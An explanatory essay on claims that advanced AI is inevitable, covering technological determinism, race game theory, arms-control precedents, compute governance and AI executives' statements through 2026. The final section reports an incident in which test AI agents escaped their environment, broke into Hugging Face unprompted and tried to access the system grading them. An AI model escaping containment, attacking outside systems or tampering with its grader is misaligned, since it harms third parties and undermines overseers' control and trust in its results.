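# Claims that advanced AI is inevitable, and their effect on resistance

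## What it means to say that advanced AI is inevitable

An inevitability claim is the statement that someone will build advanced AI regardless of what people choose or do. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) traces the idea from the computer scientist John McCarthy, who argued in 1961 that machines would eventually solve the most complex problems, to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who wrote in 2005 that AI was bound to surpass human intelligence. It also cites Bareis and Katzenbach's earlier comparison of policy documents, which found that the governments of China, the United States, France and Germany all present AI as inevitable and disruptive.

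Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order "regardless of what choices we make now". They also write that machines will take over virtually every job and that "we should be glad". The three founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for a job there.

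Someone who believes that advanced AI is inevitable seems to have little reason to write to a legislator, join a protest or refuse to use a chatbot. Even if the belief is true, it remains an open question whether people who hold it actually resist less.

### Four statements

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil run together four statements that a person can hold separately:

1. Advanced AI is likely.
2. Advanced AI will come whatever anyone does (the inevitability claim).
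3. Nobody can slow or regulate it, so trying is pointless (the futility claim).
4. People should therefore accept it.

None of these follows from the one before, as a simpler example shows. Suppose a supermarket chain has applied to build on a field at the edge of a small town, and councils approve nine such applications in ten. The store is likely, but that approval rate already reflects the usual amount of local objection, and a town that objects far more than usual may get the application refused. Now suppose the law gives the chain a right to build there sooner or later, so the council cannot refuse. It can still delay the work for three years, cap the floor space and make the chain pay for a roundabout. Finally, suppose the council has no powers at all. Residents can still think the store is a bad thing and shop elsewhere. Anyone who says they should welcome it has to show that it will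 be good for the town, and the odds of its opening don't show that.

The same gaps show up in what people say about AI. The safety researcher Paul Christiano gives roughly a one-third chance of superintelligence within a year "on the current development trajectory", and also says that people will probably need to slow the process down. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes both remarks. They are consistent because the forecast describes what happens if nobody changes course.

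Even Barnett and colleagues don't make the full futility claim. They concede that delaying or regulating a technology "may be possible" and deny only that humanity can forgo it for good. They also say that the real choice is whether to hasten the change or wait for others to start it, which means the date depends on what people do. To support the fourth statement, they add new arguments about medical cures and material abundance, which would be just as strong or weak if full automation were entirely optional.

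Opposing regulation is different from claiming that advanced AI is inevitable. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposes anything "to control and stifle" the technology and will not allow it. Since Trump promises to block controls, he presumably thinks that somebody could impose them.

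### Technological determinism

Many inevitability claims rest on technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. In *Technological or Media Determinism*, Chandler tentatively credits the term to the American economist Thorstein Veblen and describes a theory in which technology is the "prime mover" of history. Chandler objects that the theory reduces complex social changes to a single cause and treats "Technology" as one thing, when the word covers tools, methods, organisations and much else.

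The economist Robert Heilbroner made the classic argument that technology advances along a single path in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). He argued that this is why the steam-mill followed the hand-mill, and that no society can reach nuclear power before it has mastered electricity. As evidence, he noted that inventors often make the same discovery at the same time, that advances come in small steps, so nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500, and that scientists can roughly predict what technology will be capable of decades ahead. He thought technology follows this path because a society can apply only what it knows and must also be able to make the parts. James Watt and Matthew Boulton, for example, understood their steam engine well enough but still struggled to fit the piston to the cylinder.

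This thesis is narrower than the inevitability claim, because a fixed order of steps does not determine whether or when a society takes the next one. Heilbroner limited his argument to societies that want to develop such technology, and he granted that rewards and public policy affect where advances occur. For instance, manufacturing with interchangeable parts failed to take root in France and England because it lacked government interest or a market, and it succeeded in America largely because of government support. He ended by linking the problem to a period in which technical change had sped up but the means of controlling it were still rudimentary. On that account, technology looks unstoppable partly because the institutions that could stop it do not exist yet.

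Later critics went further and argued that belief in technological inevitability helps make itself true. In *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, Dotson (2015) argues that citizens and officials who think technology follows its own logic come to see government's job as helping people adapt, so they leave the decisions to firms and markets. Technology then does govern society, and everyone's experience confirms the original belief. His main example is American farming, where mid-century talk of "agribusiness" made large industrial farms look like the next stage of progress and, he argues, helped turn policy towards corporate subsidies.

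Dotson also rejects the idea that people will build whatever they can build. OpenAI's Sam Altman once expressed this idea as "Technology happens because it is possible", a line quoted in the newsletter Obsolete. Dotson argues that if this were true, every economically feasible invention would exist by now, and the record of promising technologies that failed suggests otherwise. This refutes the general rule but leaves open whether AI is a special case, with rewards so large that someone will always go ahead.

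The vicious circle is a more interesting idea but less well supported. In the farming example, the rhetoric and the policy moved together, but powerful interests were pushing both, so it is hard to tell how much the rhetoric added. Dotson's hypothesis about how a belief affects politics is plausible but needs testing.

Other critics focus on who is making the prediction. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, sees "politics masked as predictions" in the warnings of executives who are racing to build the technology they warn about. That may be right, but a self-serving prediction can still come true, and listeners who believe it may become discouraged whatever the speaker's motive.

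There is also a risk of seeing determinism where there is none. Oldenburg and Papyshev read one manifesto-style text from each of three camps: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which fears human extinction; the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI to go faster; and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which works on present harms. They conclude that all three treat the future of AI as largely fixed unless their own remedy prevails. That exception matters, because believing a remedy could work means believing the outcome can be changed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is asking for a global off switch for AI development because it thinks disaster is likely but can still be prevented.

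### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is loosely AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work that people can do. More precise definitions differ enough that a system can count as AGI under one and not another. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores systems from 0% to 100% using the kinds of test that psychologists give to people. Other definitions are based on whether a system can replace workers, or on how efficiently it learns new skills.

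Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested the claim that AGI has already arrived because current systems beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The paper assessed this claim under five families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The evidence supported the claim under the performance-based family but not under three others, and the economic family could not be assessed without data on how far AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, so the details are open to dispute. Still, a speaker who says "AGI is inevitable" may mean something that another person thinks has already happened and a third thinks is a long way off.

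Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Politicians now use the word more loosely. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by the US legislators Sanders and Casar, applies it to any system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, and to any system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first definition is close to what others call AGI. According to Hürriyet Daily News, the Trump administration prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general. Pollsters who ask about superintelligence may therefore collect opinions on different things.

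Fatalism is the belief that nothing anyone does will change the outcome. A pessimist, by contrast, may think the odds are terrible but still believe that effort improves them. Fatalism can also be partial. Hashim and colleagues report that some people in AI safety have given up hope of a policy solution because they expect dangerous systems within months. These people are fatalistic about policy, but some may be working harder than ever on other approaches. Hashim and colleagues also quote the journalist Kelsey Piper, who points out that anyone who writes off legislation and treaties has to rely on persuading the companies to slow down voluntarily.

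Resistance is action meant to stop, slow or restrict AI. *Down with AI doom* (Devlin, 2026) gives examples from Britain and elsewhere: lawsuits over copyright, marches against data centres, and tens of thousands of letters to members of parliament about private data. Refusing to use a product can also count, although the motive is often unclear. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that 42% of those surveyed deliberately limit their use of AI, with privacy among the main reasons. Some of them surely want less AI in the world, but others may only want to keep information such as their medical history from chatbot companies.

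Accommodation means going along with an AI system or its owners despite disapproving of them, so enthusiastic use does not count. It ranges from reluctant use to active support. People can accommodate AI and resist it at the same time. For example, an office worker might use an AI assistant because their manager insists on it, and also vote for a candidate who promises to restrict it.

### Three things people might accommodate

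A person can accommodate a company's product, an economy that AI systems largely run, or an AI system acting against human control. Evidence about products is plentiful, and commentators tend to overextend it to the other two.

*AI: the growing UK pushback* (Devlin, Stilgoe and colleagues, 2026) describes the survey behind the King's College figures, a poll of 2,055 UK adults in June 2026. The youngest adults were more likely than others to use AI regularly, and they also saw more risk than benefit in it. Across all ages, Devlin reports, 70% said they would find it difficult or impossible to avoid AI. People seem to be going along with AI, and in the case of AI products they probably are. Employers adopt the tools and phone makers build them into their software, so refusing to use them is inconvenient and sometimes means losing a job.

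Accommodating an AI-led economy is a larger concession than using a chatbot. It might mean accepting that AI systems make most decisions about investment, hiring and production, and that one's income depends on whoever owns them. A single person cannot opt out by changing an app setting, and the arrangement may be very hard to reverse. Going along with an AI system that has escaped its operators' control is even further from ordinary chatbot use. It could mean running errands for the system, hiding it, or declining to help the people trying to shut it down. Someone who grudgingly lets a chatbot draft emails has shown almost nothing about whether they would do any of this, and may not think of the chatbot as a side in a conflict.

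### Two questions and the evidence they need

Experiments would give the clearest evidence of whether believing that advanced AI is inevitable reduces resistance to it. Researchers would show a random half of the participants a message saying that it is inevitable, check that the message changed what they believe, and then count the petitions they sign, the money they give and the letters they send. Changes in attitude alone are weaker evidence, since people often favour a law but do nothing to support it.

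Surveys can cover far more people but leave the direction of cause unclear. People who have already decided not to act may find it comforting to think that nothing would have helped, and in Dotson's circle, if it exists, belief and inaction would reinforce each other. Following the same people over several years would help, as would asking better questions. Asking when AGI will arrive measures belief in the first of the four statements, but a study of resistance needs to measure belief in the second and third. Researchers can also study how legislators, campaigners, workers and developers act when the stakes are real, but they cannot rerun events without the inevitability claims. Collecting the claims is not enough. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they cannot explain how deterministic ideas reach policymakers, and suggest interviews to find out.

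Claims that advanced AI is inevitable could weaken resistance, because people may talk themselves into liking what they expect (rationalisation), or strengthen it, because people may oppose what threatens their freedom (reactance).

The other question is whether belief in inevitability lowers people's accommodation threshold, which is how likely they must think an AI side's victory is before they will go along with it. The side might be a company, a government or an AI system. Someone might put the chance of victory at 40% and be willing to go along once it reached 70%. A persuasive inevitability claim might raise their estimate to 80%, and they would then give in with their threshold unchanged. Or the claim might leave the estimate alone and lower the threshold to 30%, perhaps by making surrender seem less shameful. An observer would see the same behavior in both cases, but a more sober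 forecast would reverse the effect only in the first.

To learn whether inevitability claims change the odds at which people give in, or only their estimate of those odds, researchers would have to fix the odds. They could describe a conflict, state that the AI side has a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of winning, and ask participants what they would do, after showing an inevitability claim to only some of them. If those who read the claim give in at lower stated odds, it has lowered their threshold for yielding. The study would also have to specify what people would be yielding to, since a person might yield to a dominant company at 50% but never to a rogue AI system. For products, researchers can check the answers against behaviour. Nobody has yet watched a population decide whether to side with an AI system that is escaping human control, so evidence on that has to come from comparisons with how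 people have treated human victors, or from hypothetical scenarios, in which people can say they would resist without risking anything.

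## The arguments that advanced AI cannot be stopped, and the replies

If nobody can stop advanced AI, people who give up resisting it are being realistic. So it matters whether inevitability claims are true, as well as how they affect the people who hear them. Their defenders mostly argue that AI is too useful to forgo, that a rival will build it, that the knowledge is already public, or that progress follows a law of nature.

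### AI is too useful not to build

Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, make this argument more carefully than most, because they accept that governments have blocked some technologies and try to say which. They argue that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, gas and dams could supply electricity at a similar price. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to limit their spread. They conclude that prevention fails when a technology quickly gives its adopters overwhelming economic or military advantages. They think AI will do so, since a machine can in principle perform any task, and a country that refused it would soon fall far behind. They also don't expect the world to settle for AI that only assists workers, because a cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, while a factory could make a thousand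 robots to clean a thousand rooms at once.

Like Heilbroner, they also point to simultaneous inventions. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Ten years earlier, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray had filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. These cases are good evidence that individual inventors are replaceable. If Hall had given up, the world would still have had cheap aluminium. But no government was trying to stop any of these inventors, so the cases are poor evidence about what happens when the law forbids everyone to develop a technology.

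Drago answers the essay point by point in *Technocalvinism*. Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the inventions that separate civilisations arrived at independently, but Drago replies that the Aztecs put wheels on toys and never on carts. He argues that a shortage of draught animals doesn't explain this, because people can push a handcart. Defenders of the theory could say that Mexico did eventually adopt the wheel, since Mexico City is full of cars today. Drago's best point is his reply that no evidence could count against the theory if every late adoption confirms it and every technology that is never adopted is judged not to have been decisive. To make the theory testable, Barnett and colleagues would need some way to measure a technology's decisive advantage before seeing whether people adopted it.

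Drago also asks why a company would recruit engineers to bring about something inevitable. This argument is weaker, because Mechanize's founders say only that others would do it later, and being first can be worth a lot of money. He also uses the example of renewable energy. Governments subsidised wind and solar power for years before they could compete with coal, which shows that people can steer technology by paying for a substitute. But it doesn't show that people can steer technology without a substitute, and nobody knows yet whether AI that assists workers can compete with AI that replaces them.

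The journalist Garrison Lovely gives a more general reply in his Guardian essay *Human-level AI is not inevitable*. He argues that technology comes from deliberate human choices, and that people have shaped the forces behind those choices before. Kulveit adds that humanity may become better at acting together, a possibility that Mechanize's founders leave out. How much weight these replies deserve depends on what people have managed to restrain.

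### What governments have restrained before

Barnett and colleagues list failed attempts to control technology. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored the printing press but could not hold back Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers carried the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, then gave up within about five years as the software spread online. In each case the technology already existed and was easy to copy. Superintelligence differs on both counts as long as nobody has built it and building it takes a very large data centre.

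Human cloning is the best-known success in stopping a technology. After scientists in Edinburgh cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, President Bill Clinton halted federal funding for research on cloning people, and governments elsewhere took similar steps. Karpf, in *the myth of technological inevitability*, reviewed WIRED magazine's coverage from 1997 to 2002 and found repeated, confident predictions that somebody would clone a human anyway. The physicist Richard Seed declared in 1998 that cloning was inevitable and that someone else would do it if he didn't. A 2001 cover story predicted a human clone within a year. Thirty years after Dolly, there is no confirmed case.

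Karpf's explanation is that rogue geniuses don't make breakthroughs. Cloning Dolly the sheep took 277 attempts, and a secret project to clone a human would have needed a whole team willing to deceive their university and risk their careers. Frontier AI also needs large teams and expensive equipment, but private investors are eager to fund it, whereas few people ever expected to get rich or win a war by cloning. Barnett and colleagues call cloning a genuine counterexample but discount it for this reason, and because they consider a single generation too short a test.

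Nuclear weapons are a closer match. No agreement prevented their invention, and nine countries now have them, but governments did restrain their spread and their numbers. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, and most countries that could have built a bomb have not. American and Russian inspectors visited each other's nuclear sites from 1995 to 2020, with one gap, under the START arms-reduction treaties. Control was easier because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which few plants can make and inspectors can measure. Advanced chips play a similar part in AI. Unlike AI, though, a bomb has no civilian customers and cannot be copied over the internet.

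The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapon and has been in force since 1975, but it has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret programme into the early 1990s. Most other governments seem to have complied, partly because biological weapons are slow, unpredictable and liable to infect the side that releases them. An AI system that nobody can control would also threaten its owner, and inspectors would struggle to find small AI projects just as they struggle to find small laboratories. Armed forces want AI far more than they wanted biological weapons, though, so the convention is a weak precedent.

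Supersonic passenger flight ended even though the aircraft worked and had paying customers. The US Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and two years later the United States banned civil aircraft from breaking the sound barrier over land because of the noise. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, mostly across the Atlantic, and nothing replaced it. The American ban stood for more than fifty years, until President Trump ordered regulators to lift it in June 2025. Fuel bills probably did at least as much as the law to end supersonic travel, and passengers could always take a slower plane. Governments also have a stronger reason to pursue advanced AI, since a country without it might lose a war, while going without fast airliners meant losing some prestige.

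None of these cases involved governments permanently giving up something that promised both large profits and military power, so they fit Barnett and colleagues' rule, but the rule rests on few examples. Nuclear weapons, the most important example, also show that countries can limit something of enormous military value for decades when it depends on an ingredient they can count. Countries find it much harder to hold back when an enemy might be going ahead. The United States started its atomic bomb project largely because it feared that Germany would build one first.

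### If we stop, a rival will build it

This argument is easier to answer when it is about companies than when it is about countries. According to Quartz, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued in January 2026 that the prize is so great that nobody inside the race can be trusted to slow it down. If so, the rule has to come from outside the race, and a national law that binds every company removes each one's reason to fear the others. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that talk of an unstoppable race gives governments an excuse to do nothing. It adds that the Biden and Trump administrations both went further and pushed American companies to win.

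The strongest argument against stopping is that a country's laws don't bind its rivals, so they could continue if it stopped. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The think tank cited a plan announced by Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

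*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) shows how a government could reach this conclusion while taking the danger seriously. Suppose the United States is on the verge of superintelligence and estimates a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also estimates a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if America doesn't, and it regards Chinese supremacy as no better than extinction. Building carries a 10% risk of the worst outcome, compared with 20% for holding back, so it builds. But this calculation treats China's behaviour as fixed. An agreement that cut the 20% to below 10% would make holding back the less risky choice.

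Suppose the two countries each choose whether to pause or build, and we score the results in points. If both pause, each gets 6. If only one builds, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both build, they share the gains, but rushing harms them both, so each gets 3. In the payoff table, the first number in each cell is the American score.

| | China pauses | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| US pauses | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
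| US builds | 10, 0 | 3, 3 |

If China pauses, the United States gets 10 points by building advanced AI and 6 by pausing. If China builds, the United States gets 3 points by building and 0 by pausing. The United States therefore builds whatever China does. China reasons the same way, so they get 3 points each, when they could have had 6 each if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

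Now suppose both countries also fear that an AI system will escape control. The chance of this is 10% if one country builds and 15% if both do, because racing makes them careless. Such a disaster would take 50 points from each country, whoever caused it, so each loses an average of 5 points if one builds and 7.5 if both build.

| | China pauses | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| US pauses | 6, 6 | −5, 5 |
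| US builds | 5, −5 | −4.5, −4.5 |

The United States now does better to pause if China pauses, scoring 6 points instead of 5, but still does slightly better to build if China builds. Neither country gains by switching alone when both pause or both build, so the result depends on what each expects of the other, a situation called a trust dilemma. With these numbers, each country should pause if it sees more than a one-in-three chance that the other will. If a disaster meant losing 80 points, each would do better to pause even while the other built, and if it meant losing less than 40, the game would again be a prisoner's dilemma.

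Verification can help even if neither government fears a disaster. In the first table, a country gains by cheating because it scores 10 while the other country pauses. If inspectors spot a secret project early enough for the other country to start building too, the cheat scores only 3. If they catch more than about 57% of such projects, cheating scores less on average than the 6 points from keeping the agreement. In the second table, neither country wants to cheat on a partner that is pausing, so the inspectors only have to reassure each side that the other has paused.

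Katzke and Futerman argue that the real race is a trust dilemma. They reason that racing makes sense only if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, but a system that powerful would also be dangerous. Losing control of it would be catastrophic. A nuclear-armed rival that expected to be at the owner's mercy might attack first. At home, the few people in charge of the system could overthrow the government. Secrecy doesn't solve the problem, because America loses its lead if China can steal the technology, and China has more reason to attack if it can't. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

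Their payoff table gives each country 10 points if both hold back, 2 for racing alone and 1 if both race. On those figures, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will do so is more than one in nine. But a country that values winning alone at 12 points is back in a prisoner's dilemma. The disagreement is about whether a government would rather win the race or have nobody race, which a payoff table cannot settle.

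Roussel and colleagues let several of these quantities vary in a more detailed model. They set the chance of catastrophe from racing at 15%, based loosely on surveys of AI researchers, and then ask how bad a catastrophe must be before pausing is the better choice. Countries are most tempted to race when they are evenly matched. Pausing is easier to sustain if the winner's advantage is smaller, or if neither side is sure that superintelligence is possible. When one country is well ahead, it may pause out of caution while the other races on in the hope of overtaking it. In that case, a treaty would have to give the country behind a reason to stop as well.

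Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a moratorium looks limited now, but they think it is growing. They cite open letters from scientists and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The model depends on what leaders in Washington and Beijing believe, and the letters and poll are weak evidence of that. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

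The other side has interests too. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, notes that defence contractors and procurement offices benefit from warnings that China or Russia will win. Lindsay considers AGI almost impossible, a view that few people in either government seem to share. Still, a warning from someone who profits from it needs to be backed by independent evidence of what the rival is doing.

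### The knowledge is already public

Andy Grove of the chip maker Intel made a broad version of this argument in 1998, saying, in a remark that Karpf quotes, that whatever can be done will be done, if not by established companies then by new ones. The more specific argument about AI is that researchers have published many of the methods for training advanced models, thousands of engineers know how to use them, and anyone can download the weights of some capable models (the numbers that make a trained model work). No law can make people forget all this, and the failure of American controls on encryption suggests that controls on AI would fail too.

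Peter Barnett gives the best reply in *The Closing Window* (2026). He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is a different person from Mechanize's Matthew Barnett. He points out that knowing how to train a frontier model isn't enough, because training one may take 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised chips. A few factories make nearly all the most advanced chips, and relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. Governments can therefore control the equipment without restricting the knowledge, much as they control enriched uranium but not physics textbooks.

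This reply holds only while training needs that much equipment. Researchers keep finding more efficient methods, and Peter Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If the trend held, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take a single chip in about ten and a half years at the slowest rate, or in less than three years at the fastest. Any lasting restriction would therefore have to cover some research as well as chips, which is far more intrusive and harder to check.

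The reply also fails for any model that already exists. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and a model that took a huge data centre to train can run on a few chips. Once somebody publishes the weights, a government has no practical way to recover every copy. The argument from public knowledge therefore holds for released models but not, for now, for more powerful models that nobody has trained.

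### Progress follows a law of nature

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a movement that wants technology, especially AI, to advance as fast as possible. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, attributes e/acc's popularity among technologists outside AI to their worry that public concern about the industry could put an end to technology itself. The movement's manifesto compares progress to an engine that "cannot be stopped" and a ratchet that turns only one way.

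The physicist Guillaume Verdon, writing as Beff Jezos, sets out the reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. He starts from Jeremy England's work on how matter can rearrange itself to draw more energy from its surroundings. He infers that the universe strongly favours futures in which matter captures more energy and converts it into entropy, or disorder. Living things do this by copying themselves, and intelligent ones do it better because they can spot new resources. He also regards capitalism as a form of intelligence, one that moves resources to wherever they are most useful. Greater intelligence should therefore keep winning, and he calls the limit of this process the "technocapital singularity".

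*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns", which holds that technology advances exponentially and that a moment of radical transformation, the Singularity, is therefore certain. But any past exponential growth happened while people kept paying for research, and it does not mean they have to continue.

Beff appeals to physics, but the physics is too general to support his conclusion. The Earth obeyed the laws of thermodynamics for billions of years without computers, and the Moon obeys them without life. A forest fire and a data centre both turn useful energy into waste heat, and nothing in thermodynamics favours the data centre, let alone guarantees AGI.

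Beff also assumes in his notes that people have a choice. He complains that heavy regulation slows progress and wants his readers to help speed it up, neither of which would make sense if the pace were fixed. The movement's slogan, "accelerate or die", also implies that slowing down is possible, though fatal. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* attacks the slogan as a false choice.

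Beff makes a better argument in the notes when he writes that a society which tries to control change from above will eventually lose to one that keeps adapting. That could well be true of a society that restrains AI while its rivals do not. But this is the earlier argument about rivals and has nothing to do with entropy. It loses its force if the rivals accept the same limits.

He also urges people to follow the "will of the universe", but even if he is right about where nature tends, people are still free to resist it. One commenter on the notes imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her body's nutrients should return to the ecosystem.

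### How governments could lose the ability to stop AI

Peter Barnett's main concern is whether governments will still be able to restrain AI by the time they want to. He considers an international agreement that forbids training runs above a set amount of computing power. To enforce it, governments would move AI chips into monitored data centres, exempting only small groups of chips, and track new chips from the factory to make sure they went nowhere else. They would also restrict research that made the limit easier to evade, and inspectors would check that other countries were doing the same. People could keep using existing models.

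Several present conditions make this feasible. Factories and data centres are few enough to watch. Few researchers can advance the frontier, so a government would struggle to recruit them for a secret project unnoticed. Because the United States and China dominate both AI and world politics, a deal between them could bring in most other countries. Peter Barnett notes that enemies can accept intrusive checks, as the START inspections show. He also assumes that existing models cannot cause a catastrophe or do much to help build one that could. This condition is the least secure, since AI companies are racing to automate their own research and each new model could make it false.

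He describes fifteen ways governments could lose the option and rates how reversible each is. The four he considers reversible are mostly political, such as lobbying by AI companies or a government's refusal to admit inspectors. Six others would be hard to undo. For example, smuggling and ordinary sales could spread chips too widely to trace, and better methods could let developers train one model across many small sites. Economies could come to depend on AI so heavily that voters would not accept limits. A war between the United States and China would also rule out negotiations when they were most needed.

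The remaining five are almost impossible to reverse. They include more efficient training methods, which nobody can uninvent, and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, even one its developer keeps secret. Training creates many copies of a model across many chips, and there is no way to prove to a suspicious rival that every copy is gone. Governments would then have to monitor the running of AI as well as its training, down to clusters of a few chips. If the model could also spread and acquire computing power without human help, even shutting down parts of the internet might not stop it.

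Nobody knows where the points of no return lie, so Peter Barnett recommends acting early. Governments could fit new chips with devices that report their location, encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips, and limit exports of chip-making machines. They could also fund ways to tell training from ordinary use without reading everyone's data, and start talks between Washington and Beijing. He thinks these steps would require relatively little sacrifice, and none of them commits a government to a halt. The full agreement would require much more, possibly including foreign inspectors at military sites, regular interviews with scientists and, in the extreme, force against a country that cheats. No government has tried anything like it with AI, so estimates of its feasibility are based on chip supply and arms control.

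### Whether any of the arguments shows that stopping is impossible

The argument about rivals shows that stopping advanced AI is hard, and that one country acting alone may achieve little. AI's usefulness makes stopping harder, since every government and company has something to gain by breaking an agreement to stop. Neither argument shows that stopping is impossible, because both depend on incentives, which change when governments can check on one another or come to fear the same disaster. The argument from natural law doesn't even show that stopping is hard, except where it relies on the argument about rivals.

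The argument from public knowledge comes closest to showing that advanced AI cannot be stopped, because it could become true. If a dangerous model were already on thousands of private computers, or if a hobbyist could train one at home, no plausible treaty would be enough. Whether it is too late to stop advanced AI depends partly on how many chips are untracked, how much computing power a dangerous model needs and what existing models can already do. Those facts can change within months, so a claim that was false in 2023 could be true a few years later.

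## What AI company leaders have said, and how it changed in 2026

In January 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that the world could not substantially slow the development of AI. In September he asked the whole industry to slow down, and leaders of three rival companies agreed the same day. Most such statements are on the speakers' own websites and social media accounts, so they are easy to date and check. They are better evidence of what the leaders said than of what they believed, and they don't show whether anyone who heard that AI was unstoppable became less willing to resist it.

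Leaders of AI companies often predict that powerful AI will arrive soon. They have said much less often that nobody can stop it.

### Before 2026

On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The two men founded OpenAI with others that December, and the email later became public through Musk's lawsuit against the company. Altman's belief that AI could not be stopped gave him a reason to build it himself, on the further assumption that he would do it better than Google.

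Musk has warned about AI more often than he has called it unstoppable. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months, and that July he announced his own AI company, xAI. When xAI launched its Grok 4 model in July 2025, he said he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that AI would turn out badly, because he would at least like to be alive to see it. He was describing his own acceptance of that possibility, not claiming that nobody could prevent it.

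Amodei was more definite, saying in a podcast interview from before 2026, *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, that pausing AI was "just not possible". He said that foreign adversaries would keep developing it and that proposing even slight limits had set trillions of dollars of capital against him. The second obstacle, lobbying, can make a pause very hard to pass, but legislators have sometimes overcome it. Amodei preferred to look for safety measures that would slow the technology only a little or not at all.

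### Amodei's essay of January 2026

On 26 January, Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on AI's dangers. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted its opening, where he calls the coming years a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable". Near the end, he makes the stronger claim that "stopping or even substantially slowing the technology is fundamentally untenable". He argues that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that its creation was "probably inevitable" once people had invented the transistor, or perhaps once they had learned to control fire. He also relies on the argument about rivals, and sees no way to make authoritarian countries stop.

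This is an inevitability claim, softened by "probably", and it comes close to a futility claim, though Amodei did not say that all restraint is pointless. He described a path to "a slight moderation" in which democracies deny their rivals advanced chips and the machines that make them. That would give the democracies a lead of a few years, part of which they could use to build AI more carefully, under laws that bind all their companies. He also thought there was a decent chance that much stronger action would be justified later, if clearer evidence of imminent danger appeared.

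In the same essay, Amodei rejected a different inevitability claim, calling the idea that AI will inevitably destroy humanity "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". He did not ask whether the belief that nobody can slow AI might also be self-fulfilling. He complained that American policymakers had mostly rejected even chip controls and modest regulation, and he blamed the money at stake. Money probably did matter most, but a legislator who thinks a slowdown is untenable has one more reason to vote against a first step towards one.

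### What changed his mind

Anthropic softened its position before Amodei's September essay. In June 2026 the company reported that its Claude model was writing more than 80% of the code merged into its systems. AI was helping to build better AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the company's view that full recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable". Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing development, loosely modelled on the treaties that limited intermediate-range nuclear missiles. It wanted a pause to be possible but did not yet call for one. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) finds this hard to take seriously, and notes that a pause would suit Anthropic because its revenue would continue while its competitors stood still.

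On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must improve their models more slowly. The first of his two reasons was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was doing more of the work of building its successors.

The other was an incident in July. OpenAI was testing a large group of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, when the agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had asked them to attack it. They also tried to get into the system that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group with the same faults could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He said similar but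 milder incidents had happened at Anthropic.

He also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought an extra year or two with current models could greatly reduce the danger.

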